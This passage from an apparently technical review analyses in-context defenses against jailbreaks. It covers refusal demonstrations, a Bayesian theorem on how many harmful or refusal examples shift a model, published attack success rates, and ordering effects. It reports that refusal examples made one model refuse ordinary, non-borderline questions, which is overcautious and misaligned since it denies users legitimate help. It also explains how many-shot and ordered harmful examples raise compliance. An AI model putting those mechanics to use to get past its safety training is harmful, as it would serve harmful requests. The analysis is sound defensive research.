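| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 42.6% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 47.3% | 4.7% |

On the first version, which is built on Llama-2, two example refusals stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers but raised the share of ordinary questions the model refused from 2% to 31%. Some of these questions were not borderline, such as one asking how environmental factors contribute to the symptoms of an illness. On version 1.5, which is built on Mistral, the examples stopped far fewer harmful answers and caused almost no extra refusals of ordinary questions. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by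 searching for words such as "sorry", so the exact figures are rough, but the rise on the first version is too large for that to explain.

Adding more refusals made the first version less likely to refuse ordinary questions, bringing the rate down to 6.3% with sixteen examples. Xue and colleagues present this as a remedy, but over the same range the share of harmful questions answered rose from 13.4% to 32.6%. The extra examples seem to have weakened the effect of the refusals on both kinds of question.

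Their other remedy was to mix refusals with examples of helpful answers, so that the model had a pattern for both. The order mattered a great deal. The model gave the fewest harmful answers, but refused the most ordinary questions, when the helpful answers came first and the refusals last. With the refusals first, it refused few ordinary questions but answered harmful ones nearly as often as with no defense. A random order gave results in between, and they adopted it as a compromise.

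This agrees with SafeEnd's placement test, in which the examples nearest the end of the prompt had the most influence. It also suggests that ICD's protection may fade over a normal conversation, even without an attacker. ICD puts its refusals at the beginning, and a series of helpful answers follows them, so after ten or twenty turns the prompt looks much like the refusals-first arrangement.

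## Why would one or two refusals change a model's behavior?

In the first version of *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei and colleagues informally compared examples in a prompt to fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse by adjusting its parameters until sample refusals become more likely. One or two refusals in a prompt might have a similar but much smaller effect for as long as they stay there, without changing the parameters.

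This is only an analogy, and it doesn't indicate how many examples should be enough. In 2024 Wei and colleagues replaced it with a theorem.

### The theorem

The theorem treats an aligned model as a blend of two imaginary ones:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. P_H is the probability under a harmful component, which tends to comply with any request, and P_S is the probability under a safe component, which tends to refuse harmful requests. The harmful component's share is λ, a number between 0 and 1 that safety training makes small but never zero.

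The prompt is evidence about which component is producing the conversation. This idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), in which Xie, Liang and Raghunathan argued that a model trained on long, coherent documents has to infer what kind of document it is reading to continue it, and uses the same ability to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

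Wei and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. Both components are equally likely to produce any given request, so a request alone is no evidence for either.
2. Each component ignores the earlier conversation when it answers, so every example counts separately.
3. The components answer harmful requests very differently. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is always greater than some number Δ, in favor of the safe component for a refusal and of the harmful component for a compliant answer.

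The rest is Bayes' rule. Before any examples, the odds of the harmful component against the safe one are λ/(1 − λ). A sample request leaves them unchanged, by the first assumption. The refusal that follows is more than e^Δ times as likely under the safe component, so it multiplies the odds by at most e^(−Δ). By the second assumption each further refusal does the same, and after k of them

odds of the harmful component ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) · e^(−kΔ).

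The user's own request doesn't change the odds either, so the model answers almost as the safe component would. Wei and colleagues ask how many refusals will bring its answers within a small distance ε of the safe component's. It is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε).

For an attacker who wants to bring the model equally close to the harmful component, the number of harmful examples is

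k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε).

Only the middle term differs. In a well-aligned model λ is small, so the attacker's term, ln 1/λ, is large and the defender's, ln 1/(1 − λ), is almost zero. The attacker has to overcome the model's training, which already favors the defender.

Suppose the harmful component's share is 1% (λ = 0.01), each example shifts the odds by a factor of at least e², or about 7.4 (Δ = 2), and the target distance is ε = 0.05. The defender's sum is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70. Dividing by Δ gives 1.85, so two refusals are enough. The attacker's sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.29, or 4.15 after the same division, so the attacker needs five harmful examples.

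More safety training raises the number of examples an attacker needs only slowly, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/λ. Reducing the harmful share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, raises the number from five to seven. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), which Wei and colleagues cite for the idea of a mixture, proves a more general result. Within its framework, if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make the behavior more likely.

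The defender's half of the example is weaker than it looks, because the model doesn't need the two refusals. With none in the prompt, the harmful component's share is already 1%, which puts the model within 0.05 of the safe component. The bound doesn't show this because it is loose, in effect replacing the λ in the numerator of the odds with 1. The theorem's small number for the defender therefore mostly reflects the assumption that the model is safe at the start.

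### Does it fit the results?

The theorem fits the broad pattern that one or two refusals can have a large effect but many harmful examples overwhelm them. It can also be checked against published figures, although the following calculations are not Wei and colleagues' own. If the harmful component always answers a harmful request and the safe one never does, the attack success rate equals the harmful component's share after the model has read the prompt. The same refusals should then cut the odds of success by about the same factor, whatever the starting odds.

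| Attack in Wei and colleagues' tests | ASR without ICD | ASR with ICD | Odds of success divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA, 1 harmful example | 8% | 1% | 9 |
| ICA, 10 harmful examples | 87% | 56% | 5 |
| GCG on Vicuna | 60% | 4% | 36 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 59% | 48% | 1.6 |

The theorem fits the results well for ICA, the paper's own attack. The two refusals cut the attack's odds of success by similar factors whether it used one harmful example or ten. The difference between factors of 9 and 5 means little, since a rate of 1% rests on very few successes. The ten-example attack still succeeds more than half the time because it starts from much higher odds, which is why ICD looked far weaker against it.

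The theorem does not explain why refusals work against GCG and PAIR, because it does not model jailbreak strings separately. An adversarial suffix is part of the user's request, and by the first assumption a request cannot shift the odds between the safe and harmful components. If λ is 1% and undefended Vicuna answers 60% of GCG requests, nearly all of those answers must come from the safe component. Refusals can only bring the model closer to that component, so under the theorem they could not lower the rate much below 60%, yet they lowered it to 4%. For the theorem to allow this drop, the harmful component would have to make up more than half of Vicuna, which would contradict the premise that Vicuna is an aligned model.

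In general, the theorem limits how far the model can stray from the safe component but not how often the safe component itself gives a harmful answer. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, make this explicit in their version of the mixture:

chance of a harmful answer = p_S + (p_H − p_S) · (share of the harmful component),

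where p_S and p_H are the chances that each component answers the request harmfully. However many refusals the prompt contains, the total cannot fall below p_S.

The same refusals cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 36 for GCG but only 1.6 for PAIR, although both attacks started from almost the same success rate on the same model. An obvious repair to the theory is to count the suffix as evidence for the harmful component, but the refusals should then have worked about equally well against both attacks. Averaging could account for some of the gap, if PAIR's rewordings succeed so reliably on certain requests that a small change in the odds makes no difference. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve safe or harmful components, is that extra text at the front of the prompt breaks GCG's brittle suffixes.

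### The order and number of examples

Multiplying the odds by several factors gives the same result in any order. The theorem therefore implies that a refusal has the same effect anywhere before the user's final request. The SafeEnd placement test contradicts this, since the same refusal worked better in the middle of an attack than at the start. (SafeEnd's own position, after the request, is outside the theorem, which covers only examples that come before it.)

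The theorem also implies that ten refusals should do far more than one. In that test, a single refusal at the start cut the odds that a many-shot attack would succeed by a factor of about 1.26. If each of ten refusals did as much, the odds would fall by a factor of about 10, and the success rate would drop from 63.5% to around 15%. With ICD's ten refusals, it fell only to 55.0%. That paper's exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between 15% and 55% is very large. In Xue and colleagues' tests on a medical model, going from four refusals to sixteen even increased the share of harmful questions answered.

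Both failures come from the second assumption, that every example counts separately, and a Bayesian theory doesn't need it. Xie and colleagues already found in 2021 that the order of examples mattered in experiments on a small artificial dataset. Zhang and colleagues let the weight of each example depend on the ones before it, and they subtract a penalty when harmful examples resemble one another. The same kind of penalty for similar refusals might explain why ten refusals did so little more than one. But each correction adds quantities that researchers have to estimate, and the simple formula for how many examples are enough no longer holds.

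Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two components inside a real model. They wrote that earlier mixture theories, including Wei's, had not been directly validated by experiment. They collected internal states from Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of examples and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance between fit and simplicity, scoring 96,813, compared with 100,323 for three and 100,988 for one (lower is better). This is mild support at most, because a model's internal states may well form two groups when some prompts are full of harmful examples and others have none, whether or not the model contains anything like a safe and a harmful component.

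Wang and colleagues, who found that examples help some safety instructions and weaken others, combine the Bayesian account with one about attention. They argue that refusals strengthen a role-based prompt because each one is further evidence that the model is playing a safe assistant, and weaken a task-based prompt because they take up attention that would have gone to the instruction. However, refusals are evidence of safe behavior under either kind of prompt, and they take attention from either kind of instruction, so the theory can't predict whether refusals will help until someone decides which effect is larger in each case. Wang and colleagues also argue that text near the start of a prompt gains attention from layer to layer, which fits poorly with the SafeEnd tests, where a refusal at the start achieved little.

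### A return to the fine-tuning analogy

In the 2026 SafeEnd paper, Kejia Chen and colleagues took up the informal idea from 2023 and added measurements. They recorded the internal state of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 as each model finished reading a harmful request. They kept the request the same and put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before it. To compare the states, they projected them onto a two-dimensional map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

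With one example, the request was among the harmful prompts, which the models refuse. It moved toward the harmless prompts as the number of examples grew, and with sixteen it was entirely on their side. So the examples seem to gradually change how the model represents the request itself. The odds in the mixture theorem accumulate in the same way, so the drift fits either account.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. Earlier studies had shown that attention layers in simplified models can carry out something like gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training. From this, Chen and colleagues derive a formula in which harmful examples move the model's internal state in roughly the same direction as training on them would.

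The derivation is less conclusive than Chen and colleagues suggest when they write that it "elegantly proves" the link. It is a first-order approximation, reliable only for small changes, and moving a request from the harmful region to the harmless one is not a small change. The formula also averages over the examples. If every example pushes equally hard in the same direction, the average push from sixteen is no larger than from one, so the formula alone does not predict the growth in effect that it is meant to explain. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the approximation leaves out details of architecture, decoding and alignment.

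Their explanation of why one refusal can cancel many harmful examples also conflicts with how Llama and Qwen process text. They add the refusal's push to that of the harmful examples and treat the sum as the shift in the request's internal state. But both models process text from left to right, so later text cannot change how they represented earlier text. A refusal placed after the request can influence the answer, but it can't move the request back to the harmful side of the map.

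Chen and colleagues also say that a refusal has an unusually strong effect because safety training teaches models to answer many different harmful requests with the same narrow set of refusals. If so, one refusal should also have a strong effect at the start of the prompt, but it did very little there. Their drift measurements cover only harmful examples, so they don't show what a refusal does inside the model.

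### What a model learns from an example

Both accounts leave open whether a model learns from an example a general habit of complying or refusing, a rule about harmful requests, or just a way of starting its answers. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They mixed examples of the assistant helping with harmful requests with examples of it helping with ordinary ones, then gave four models 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random draws of examples. None of their examples shows a refusal, so the evidence on ICD is indirect.

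If the mixture theorem is right, the ordinary examples should make no difference. Both components would give much the same answer to a question about bread, so the answer is no evidence for either. Dai and Patel measured the effect with a regression, in which a negative coefficient means that more ordinary examples made the model less likely to comply with a harmful request:

| Model | Effect of ordinary examples |
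|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 |

The theorem is about right for OLMo and GPT-OSS, but not for the other two. Llama complied with 33.8% of harmful requests with no examples. With 16 harmful examples and 48 ordinary ones, its rate was 10.5 percentage points lower. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers remind such models of their role as a helpful and harmless assistant. If they are right, examples other than refusals may also make a model safer, and a friendly exchange about bread would carry less risk of over-refusal. They leave the use of ordinary examples as a defense to future work.

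Training seems to matter as well. OLMo's developers released copies of the model from several stages of its training, which few others do. Ordinary examples made the copy trained to imitate sample answers more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.092), as if it had picked up a general habit of complying. The effect disappeared after preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage, though they tested only one family of models and leave open what changed inside the model.

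The order of the examples mattered again. With 32 of each kind, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. GPT-OSS resisted the attack regardless of the order of the examples.

In another test, Dai and Patel began every sample answer with "Sure I can help with that!" Llama copied this opening in 51.5% of its refusals, agreeing to help and then declining. Gemma did so in only 0.1%. Llama's opening words are therefore largely separate from its decision to comply. This makes it more plausible that a model like Llama could copy the apology in ICD's examples and still comply.
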